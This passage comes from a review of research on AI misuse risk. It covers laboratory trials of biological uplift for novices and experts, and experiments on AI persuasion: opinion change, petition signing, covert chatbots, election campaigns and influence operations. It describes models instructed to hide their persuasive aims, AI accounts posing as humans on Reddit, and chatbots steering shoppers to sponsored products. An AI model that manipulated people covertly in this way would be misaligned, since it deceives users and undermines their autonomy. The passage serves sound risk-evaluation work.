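That is a limit of models much newer than those in the trial, but open-ended research requires more such decisions than an established procedure does. For a novice, the ability to interpret a failed experiment or an unclear image may be more relevant. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of this in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that earlier tests relied on figures selected for scientific papers, which may hide the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

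Machines may eventually take over much of the manual work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, an automated laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. People still built and configured it, prepared the supplies and fixed some of the equipment failures. Its demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that they don't show novices could do dangerous work, but they weaken the assumption that an attacker will always need hands-on laboratory skill.

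### The Los Alamos pilot and other small trials

Before the Active Site trial, laboratory studies of uplift had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a test protein. Some had an AI reasoning model and the others had only the internet. The results favoured AI but could easily have been due to chance. If three people succeeded in a trial with two groups of five, all three would be in the AI group about 8% of the time even if AI made no difference.

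The pilot therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate of uplift. In both the pilot and the larger trial, wrong answers from AI sometimes wasted participants' time. The Los Alamos researchers treated the pilot mainly as practice for designing better studies, and recorded how people used the AI system, the internet, the equipment and one another.

Some results never become public. Meta said it had run an uplift trial with novices for Llama 4 but gave no figures. Companies such as Signature Science (2026) also design laboratory tests of biological and chemical uplift. If developers are more willing to publish reassuring results, the public record will make AI look less useful to novices than it is. Too few published trials exist to tell whether this has happened.

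### Are novices the right people to test?

Testing novices makes the effect of AI easier to isolate because they start with little relevant knowledge. Novices are also numerous, so even a small chance of success for each could matter. But a real attacker might well have some training, and would then be closer to success before using any AI.

Trained people may also gain more from AI than novices do. They know what to ask and are better placed to catch a wrong answer, which the novices in the cloning task could not do. But they have less room to improve on steps they can already perform. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture. However, all their participants had so little experience that the trial can't settle the question for trained biologists.

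The evidence on trained people comes from written plans instead of laboratory work, and it is mixed. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, giving some in each group access to GPT-4. AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND study the same year also found little difference between AI and the internet alone, although safety refusals hindered participants. More recent models did better. In a 2026 test by Anthropic with 33 doctoral-level biologists, answers written with AI earned an average of 0.64 of the available credit, compared with 0.37 for those written with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

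Trained people seem to gain from current models on written tasks. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with them, so it is unknown whether they would also gain at the bench. The gap between plans and bench work might be smaller for experts than for novices, because experts already have the manual skills. A trial with experts would be harder to run. One of the Active Site trial's organisers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the task is to create something new instead of following an established procedure. Research on novel threats also requires stricter oversight.

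### Results that age before they appear

The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. According to METR, developers released four leading models during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only days before the end. As of December 2026, no published laboratory trial has given novices a model released in 2026. The trial therefore measured the effect of mid-2025 models and does not establish an upper limit on what novices can do with AI now.

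The trial remains useful because it measured how often novices succeed without AI. Experts had disagreed widely about how a novice with internet access would do, and the trial found a success rate of about 7% on the core tasks. A future trial could compare its results with that baseline, but it would still need its own internet-only group because participants and conditions will differ.

A METR author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the question sets that developers run on every model. Finding people who can run a trial is harder than funding one, since this trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench but more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Once the participants are in place, adding another model costs little. If organisers assigned different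 models to different groups, they could also begin to measure rank agreement, but they would need large groups or easier tasks to detect any difference between models.

Checking new models against participants' past mistakes, as the reanalysis did, is a quicker way to update an old trial. But it can't show whether a novice would follow the better advice, or what would go wrong next if they did.

Releasing a model before trial results are in is also riskier when anyone can download its weights, because the company cannot take them back. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards if the trial finds a problem, and METR's author thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely.

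Better models are only one reason the trial may understate what AI can do. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models couldn't use pictures of their cells to diagnose problems. People have since become more used to working with AI, and other developers keep building tools that make models easier to use. But the trial could just as well have overstated the danger, because the laboratory removed many of the obstacles an attacker would face.

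### Links outside the laboratory

An attacker would first have to acquire materials and equipment and set up a place to work without attracting attention. The trial tested none of this, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not show that participants could have set up a working laboratory. After the laboratory stage, an attacker would have to produce enough of the agent, keep it usable, and release it in a way that harms people. No published uplift trial covers these later steps, and a realistic trial of them would be unethical.

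The stages that a laboratory trial leaves out lower the absolute risk of an attack, but they don't necessarily lower the uplift from AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success in the laboratory from 5% to 10%, and that the chance of succeeding at all the other stages is 1%. The chance of a successful attack then doubles, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. If AI also doubled the chance of success at two of those other stages, the total would rise eightfold, to 1 in 250, but the uplift measured in the laboratory would still be twofold.

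## Persuasion trials: changes in opinion and in action

Tests in cyber and biology stop well short of real-world harm. Persuasion tests come closer, because in the standard test researchers try to change real people's minds and often succeed. But harm usually requires people to act on their new opinions, and the methods that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act.

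### How a trial works

Many recent trials use roughly the design of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which the journal *Science* published in December 2025:

1. Adults who sign up online for a small fee rate their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person to a treatment group or a control group.
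3. People in the treatment group chat with a model that has instructions to argue for the position. They can stop after two rounds of messages and must stop after ten. The average conversation ran to seven rounds and nine minutes. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone rates the position again. The effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's.

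If the final averages are 59 and 50, the effect is 9 points. Because the assignment is random, the two groups would have ended up with about the same average if nobody had talked to the AI. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a long way, so a 9-point effect does not mean that 9% of people changed sides.

These trials put real people in an artificial situation. Participants are paid and have agreed to a political conversation, which campaigns can't count on. They rate the position again right after the conversation, before anyone has argued the other side. They do this by moving a slider on a screen, which takes little effort and commits them to nothing. Some may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In the election experiments described below, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial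 intelligence* (2025).

### How far conversations move opinions

The *Science* study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 10.5 and 6.9.

Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed just in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Personalising the argument added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. This made a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024. Restricting access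 to the most capable models would therefore do less to prevent misuse in persuasion than in cyber, where small models fall far behind.

The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. Among people who had disagreed at the start, its effect was 26.1 points. It was also less accurate, with 30% of its claims rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16% on average. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead if the model leaves out other facts.

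Opinions about well-known candidates moved much less. In the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is still more than political advertising usually achieves. The effects were larger in the same team's experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The largest effect, more than 10 points, was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Probably few of them had thought much about the measure before, whereas nearly everyone had an opinion on Trump.

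Even the larger shifts among a candidate's opponents would rarely change a vote. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 would still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle of the scale could switch, and we can't tell from a trial's average how many of them there were.

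In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured the share of participants who supported a policy instead of points on an opinion scale. Conversations with four models from 2025 raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of up to a minute. For the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 points for AI and 5.9 for the video, but a technical fault had left the video blank, so its figure comes from an earlier study and is adjusted for the different participants. Some of AI's lead may come from holding people's attention for longer than the video did.

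These experiments also show whether opinion tests rank models consistently. The second experiment, with 6,157 people, used two prompts, a plain one and one that told the model to rely on information. Averaged over the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both issues, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, but the rankings for each prompt were very different from each other.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
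|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

*Increase in the share of participants who took the model's side, in percentage points*

GPT-5 ranks last with the information prompt and first with the other, and the Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.4. With only four models and standard errors of 2 to 5 points, that correlation is weak evidence by itself. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment, so the weakness of OpenAI's models with that prompt is probably real. A tester who tried only the information prompt, which the *Science* study had found best, would have ranked GPT-5 as the least persuasive of the four.

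### How long the change lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* study still showed 36 to 42% of the immediate effect. In the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained, or one point or less.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers invited participants back. AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is about 15% of the original effect. The researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance, and participants who returned may differ from those who didn't.

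If people kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. The 15% therefore suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the change lasts. (The comparison is loose, because the one-month and the longer figures come from different people and models.)

How much this fading reduces the harm depends on timing. An election campaign can hold its conversations in the last few days, so that most of the effect remains when people vote. Someone who wants to change a country's attitude to vaccines would have to repeat the conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects add up.

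### AI against debaters and canvassers

A campaign can already hire people to change minds, so the danger AI adds depends on how much more persuasive it is than they are. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this difference in the same study, using 16,088 text conversations on ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

The strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. To prepare for a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

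| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead | AI's effect divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

*Effects and leads in points on the 0 to 100 scale*

No individual debater or online worker did better than the AI average, but the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. When held to the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters.

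AI's lead over experts may therefore hold only in long text chats with people who read everything. In an exchange of short messages, AI might do no better than a good debater. AI would still cost far less, since the debaters earned £30 an hour and the canvassers £140.

In the last experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The researchers had first put the figures at 17.2 and 6.4 pence, a ratio of nearly three.

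The ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect in the first analysis ran from 0 to 12.8 pence, so they may have achieved almost nothing or nearly as much as the AI. The difference between the AI and the canvassers, 10.8 pence with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, is more certain. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, and might do better in person. Four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

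### From opinions to signatures

Giving away part of a bonus is a real but small action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same people, so the two can be compared.

Two experiments in the UK had 8,000 and 9,950 participants. Each person talked with a model for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, trees and child poverty. The model had instructions to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. People in the control group instead chatted about something non-political, such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and submitted the form.

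AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions, by 4.9% of the bonus in the first experiment. These results don't support the view that opinion trials exaggerate what AI can do because people change what they say more easily than what they do.

Knowing which condition changed opinions most was almost no help in guessing which one produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models with three kinds of prompt each) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

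The prompt that told the model to supply facts about the issue was better at changing opinions than at getting people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the effects on signing were nearly identical (12 and 13 points). In the second, it was again among the best at changing opinions but came last of the eight strategies on signing, with 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the techniques came first, with 23.7.

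A developer can't use a fixed discount to predict effects on action from effects on opinion. The strategies' effects on opinion ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, while their effects on signing stayed between 16.2 and 23.7 points.

A strategy that barely changed opinions therefore raised signing by at least 16 points. This means a low score in an opinion trial gives no reassurance about action, whereas a low score on a biology question set gives some, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't pass it on. The signing effects fell in a narrow range, so a campaign loses few signatures by picking the wrong strategy, and a tester who only wants to know whether AI can get people to sign hardly needs the ranking. The ranking matters to someone who has to decide which models or uses to restrict.

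At a coarser level, the results on opinion and action do agree. AI beat professional canvassers both at changing opinions and at raising money, although with different prompts. But on this evidence, opinion trials can't show which AI set-ups would produce more action.

### How much 15 conditions can show

Thousands of people took part in the petition experiments, but for the correlation each condition counts as a single observation. The usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n conditions is

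tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

The interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for r = 0.05 and n = 15, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for r = 0.18 and n = 8. If both experiments estimate the same underlying correlation, the combined estimate is about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data therefore count against a strong link between changing opinions and getting signatures, but a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

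Random error in the two measurements could also hide a link between them. The opinion results seem reliable enough, because they correlated at 0.87 with how much participants said they had learned, which would be unlikely if they were mostly noise. The signing results are more doubtful. In the second experiment, a test for differences between the eight strategies gave a value of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7. This implies that roughly 69% of the variation in signing between strategies was real ((22.4 − 7)/22.4), so noise weakened the correlation only somewhat. The first experiment had fewer than half as many people in each condition, so noise may have hidden any differences.

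The second experiment is therefore the better evidence, although it had only eight conditions. The researchers had also committed in advance to testing the correlation there, whereas in the first experiment they looked for it afterwards. An experiment with 30 or 40 conditions of 1,000 people each would come much closer to settling the question.

### Why facts might change minds without producing signatures

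Hackenburg and colleagues think changing minds and getting people to act are separate processes. Facts can win over someone who is unconvinced, but people who already agree may instead need a push, such as a concrete plan for when and how to act. The researchers split participants by their initial views and found that AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who already did.

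That would explain the missing correlation quite well. For example, in a group of 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a petition, a model that gives many facts might turn ten opponents into lukewarm supporters who don't sign, while a model that urges people to stop putting things off might get 15 supporters to sign without changing anyone's view. The first model would seem more dangerous in an opinion trial, and the second would seem more dangerous if signatures were counted.

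The evidence for this explanation is uneven. Supporters have less room to move up an opinion scale, which could produce part of the pattern, although the researchers checked for this and concluded that it did not. The split by earlier support was also exploratory. The claim that facts are what change minds looks less general than it did in 2025, because Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage for the information prompt and no clear relation between citing evidence and changing opinions. In their conversations, urging people to do something was associated with the largest changes of opinion. But they did not assign these techniques at random, so a model may have urged people more when they already seemed receptive.

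Another possible explanation is that the AI got most of the extra signatures simply by asking. Everyone in the petition experiments had the chance to sign, but only the treatment group had just spent seven minutes with an AI that urged them to. If so, all the strategies would produce similar numbers of signatures whatever else the AI said, which is roughly what happened. The experiments had no group that got a simple written request or talked to a human volunteer, so they can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of the AI's skill.

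The distinction matters most for actions more consequential than giving a signature. A polite request may be enough to get someone to fill in a form, but probably not to refuse a vaccine or change their vote. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for such decisions. A follow-up trial could easily add a group that reads a single sentence asking them to sign.

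## Persuasion without a paid audience

Outside a paid trial, a persuader first has to get people's attention, which seems to be much harder than changing their minds. When a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks, opinion moved by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. But a small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people, and there is little evidence about such harm.

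### Receiving a message and accepting it

To be persuaded, a person must first receive a message, which means seeing it and paying attention, and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller and points out that almost all research on AI persuasion skips the first step. Researchers pay people to take part in the conversation, so their trials measure only acceptance.

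The effect on a whole population is roughly a product:

average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who do

If 1 person in 100 has a conversation with a chatbot, and conversations raise support for a policy by 20 percentage points, support in the population rises by 0.2 points. The rise would be smaller if people who talk to a chatbot in ordinary life are harder to persuade than paid participants, and they may be. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the paid participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through an advertisement.

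The same team tried three ways of getting Americans to talk to a chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, first offering no reward and then offering $1 for a conversation. They also worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

| Method | Spending | Conversations | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, no reward | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 |
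| Advertisement offering $1 | $96.35 on advertising, $168 on gift cards | 102 | $2.64 |
| Prolific | not a separate campaign | not applicable | $2.39 |

*Cost of each conversation includes about 5 cents of computing*

The conversations cost little, but very few people took part. The offer of $1 appeared to 8,253 people, and only 73 of them, or 0.9%, wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. Another 29 stopped after one. If the same share of 130 million American adults responded, a campaign would get about 1.1 million conversations of two or more statements. Chen and colleagues suspect that even this is too high, because a university ran the advertisements and people respond better to universities than to other sponsors. Recruiting through Prolific is more reliable, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

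Ordinary advertising mostly avoids this problem. Viewers can't skip some YouTube advertisements, and YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign of them would reach 42 million people. An AI conversation may persuade each person more than a video does, but the video reaches far more people.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns ran into the same problem on a larger scale in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Some sent voters text messages written by AI chatbots that could carry on a conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Campaigns used such texts to hear from more voters as well as to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

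Those response rates allow only a small effect. Of 100,000 voters who got a text, 1,700 would reply. If every reply led to a conversation that raised support by 20 points, about the largest effect in the paid trials, the campaign would gain 340 supporters. If only the long conversations had that effect, it would gain 34 to 68.

AI-generated advertisements reached many more people. Campaigns and their allies spent over $187 million on nearly 300 of them, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists interviewed in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) attribute the advertisements' failure to sway voters partly to absurd scenes, such as a Trojan horse full of Democrats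 in bronze armour. One Texas voter remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't remember what the advertisements were about.

Tadepalli's essay makes the fullest case that real effects are small. He argues that if AI had changed many minds, the side that used it most should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. He thinks experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", because participants pay attention, trust the AI by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

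He is probably right that AI did not decide the election, but the polls are weak evidence for it. An effect of 0.3 points, like the one calculated above for text messages, would be too small to detect when the polls are off by four points. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements were also one-way videos, while the large effects in trials came from conversations. The midterms therefore don't contradict the trials. If only 1 or 2% of people take part in a conversation, even a very persuasive AI will hardly change the total.

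*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the 2023–2024 elections, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI, and that the alarming predictions failed partly because mass persuasion is difficult with any tool.

### Covert influence campaigns

Foreign governments have also used AI to influence public opinion, mostly without finding an audience. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

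That report is from 2024, but the campaigns before the midterms seem to have had the same difficulty. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to push more than 150,000 posts about elections in three countries. These figures measure an operation's output, which AI makes easier to increase, but they are weak evidence of how many people read any of it.

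AI has made propagandists' work easier. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes how Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and how a former editor at a Russian state outlet used it to produce articles. DiResta leaves open whether such campaigns influence public opinion. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, says most small operations fail to reach an audience but can have more impact if influencers or politicians share their material. In that case, the AI needs to persuade only a few people with large followings.

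Investigators study only the campaigns they detect, and the clumsy ones are probably easier to detect. As with cyber attacks, the known cases may therefore make the average campaign look less competent than it is.

Some campaigns don't aim to change opinions. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spread invented stories about Ukraine's president, which researchers at Clemson University tracked through social media and into Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) argues that Russia's operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. A conversation experiment wouldn't detect that, because it measures how far people's opinions move on a question the experimenters chose. It also wouldn't detect a general loss of trust, which Ahmed considers the bigger threat. His research on deepfakes suggests that people can dismiss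 real evidence as fake once they know convincing fakes exist.

Invented political content is common among recorded cases. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collected 112 cases and found political themes in 71. In 58, the content misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or believed, most often by imitating them in video or audio. But counting cases doesn't show how the content affected attitudes, which the study treats as the most fiercely disputed question in the field.

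### When people start the conversation themselves

One weakness of the argument from attention is that people now go to chatbots without being prompted by an advertisement or a text message. Between 8 and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey question, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton University. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Whoever controls the chatbot, or can influence its answers, can complete the first step of persuasion, getting someone's attention, without paying for it.

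So far, ChatGPT doesn't seem to push people in any one political direction. Just before the midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states ask it the same questions from their own accounts. It openly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers shifted by 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This small slant would tend to confirm users' existing views, but the audit didn't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

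The researchers repeated the audit with 167 people about a week after the vote, this time asking ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. It also no longer cited the election-information service it had cited in 78% of the earlier answers. A chatbot's political behaviour can evidently change within days, so the findings of an October audit may not hold in November.

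Campaigns have also begun trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots didn't recognise the office he was running for. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that chatbots would have information about the race. This was harmless and probably useful to voters, but another campaign could try the same thing with false information.

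A chatbot can also do harm when nobody is trying to persuade voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots in which 5.9% of answers contained errors that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Such errors can lose people their vote without changing their opinion of the candidates, and persuasion trials don't count those losses. The test didn't establish how many people acted on the wrong answers.

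### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what might happen if a chatbot that people already use had a hidden political aim. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the user's earlier view without revealing that it was trying to persuade.
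- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The open group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question that sorted people into supporters and opponents of the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If covert persuasion represents real conditions and the open conversation represents a trial, the real-world discount is about 0.09 on the first measure and 0.05 on the second. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

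The comparison supports that conclusion for a chatbot that waits for its topic to come up. It doesn't show that covert arguments are weaker than open ones, because the two groups also differed in exposure and timing. Everyone in the open group was meant to have a conversation about the policy, while the covert chatbot could argue only when the user came near the subject. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade, while some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old.

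Two very different explanations fit the result. If a covert conversation works exactly as well as an open one, the whole effect of 0.034 could come from about one user in eleven having one such conversation and the rest having none. Alternatively, every user may have discussed the policy several times, with each covert conversation having almost no effect. A chatbot that steered users towards the topic could have a much larger effect if the first explanation is right, but would add little if the second is.

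The petition experiments favour the first explanation. The model in those experiments also had instructions to hide its aim, but the conversations were about the petition from the start, and signing rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. This is only weak evidence, because signing a petition isn't the same as changing one's view of an economic policy. A better test would add a group whose chatbot brings up the policy unprompted at fixed intervals, and another whose chatbot does the same but is open about its aim.

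The covert effect is also small enough that it could be due to chance. If the three groups were of equal size and the researchers did not adjust for people's earlier views, the 95% interval around 0.034 would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for earlier views would narrow it. So covert persuasion may have had no effect, or up to about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

A 1-point effect could still matter if it is real. Among 20 million voters who use the same chatbot, it would change 200,000 people's position on a policy, enough to decide a close referendum. A campaign that has to buy each conversation could hardly reach so many people, but the company that runs the chatbot already does. The result is therefore more reassuring about campaigns than about developers or anyone who could secretly alter a popular model.

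### Does hiding the aim help?

The experiments don't support the general rule, assumed by many people who worry about AI persuasion, that people are most vulnerable when they don't know what is happening. One reason is that "covert" can mean either that an AI hides that it is an AI or that it hides that it is trying to persuade.

In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, hiding that a chatbot was an AI made no visible difference to how persuasive it was. The chatbot argued for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants and introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. The difference between the two groups was 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards (standard error 0.033) and 0.018 points five weeks later.

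Hiding the aim can make an AI less persuasive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored products. When the model was free to persuade as it liked, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored product. When the products carried a label and participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them, the share was 55.5%, a drop that chance could explain. When the model had instructions to conceal its intent, the share was only 40.7%, probably because a chatbot that mustn't appear to be selling has to leave out its strongest pitch.

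Evidence is mixed on whether warning people that an AI will try to persuade them makes it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Warning them beforehand reduced its effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with a range from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The AI still lowered belief by 9.1 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which studied outreach for a policy campaign, found that disclosing persuasive intent does reduce persuasion.

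These two results are compatible if a warning has a modest effect. The subject may also matter, because people who hear that a campaign is behind a message have a reason to distrust its facts, while someone correcting a conspiracy theory has no obvious vested interest. People may also object to a campaign using AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied how people in the US and UK judge such outreach, and describe one penalty for trying to persuade and another for using AI. An experiment that requires people to read the message would miss this reaction if people who disapprove stop replying outside the experiment.

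In the best-known test of covert AI on people who hadn't agreed to take part, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where members post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly credit comments that change their mind. The accounts posed as people, some with invented personal histories. The researchers gave up their plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected in 2025. Their draft had reported that the AI comments changed minds at several times the human rate, but outsiders can't properly check that result because the study was withdrawn. The forum's members weren't paid, but they had come to have their views challenged, so the AI again had an attentive audience.

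### Could trust build up over years?

Even the field experiment lasted only eight weeks, and many people will use the same chatbot for years. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided relationships with them. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. These users have far more contact with the AI than a trial participant who chats for nine minutes.

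Nobody knows whether the contact makes them easier to persuade. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that a caring chatbot left people less lonely after each conversation, but they started the next day as lonely as before. Anat Perry, a psychologist who studies empathy, found that people valued the same reply more if they thought a human had written it. She says there isn't enough research to know how relationships with chatbots will develop. If trust does build slowly, which is only a guess so far, the first eight weeks would understate the effect.

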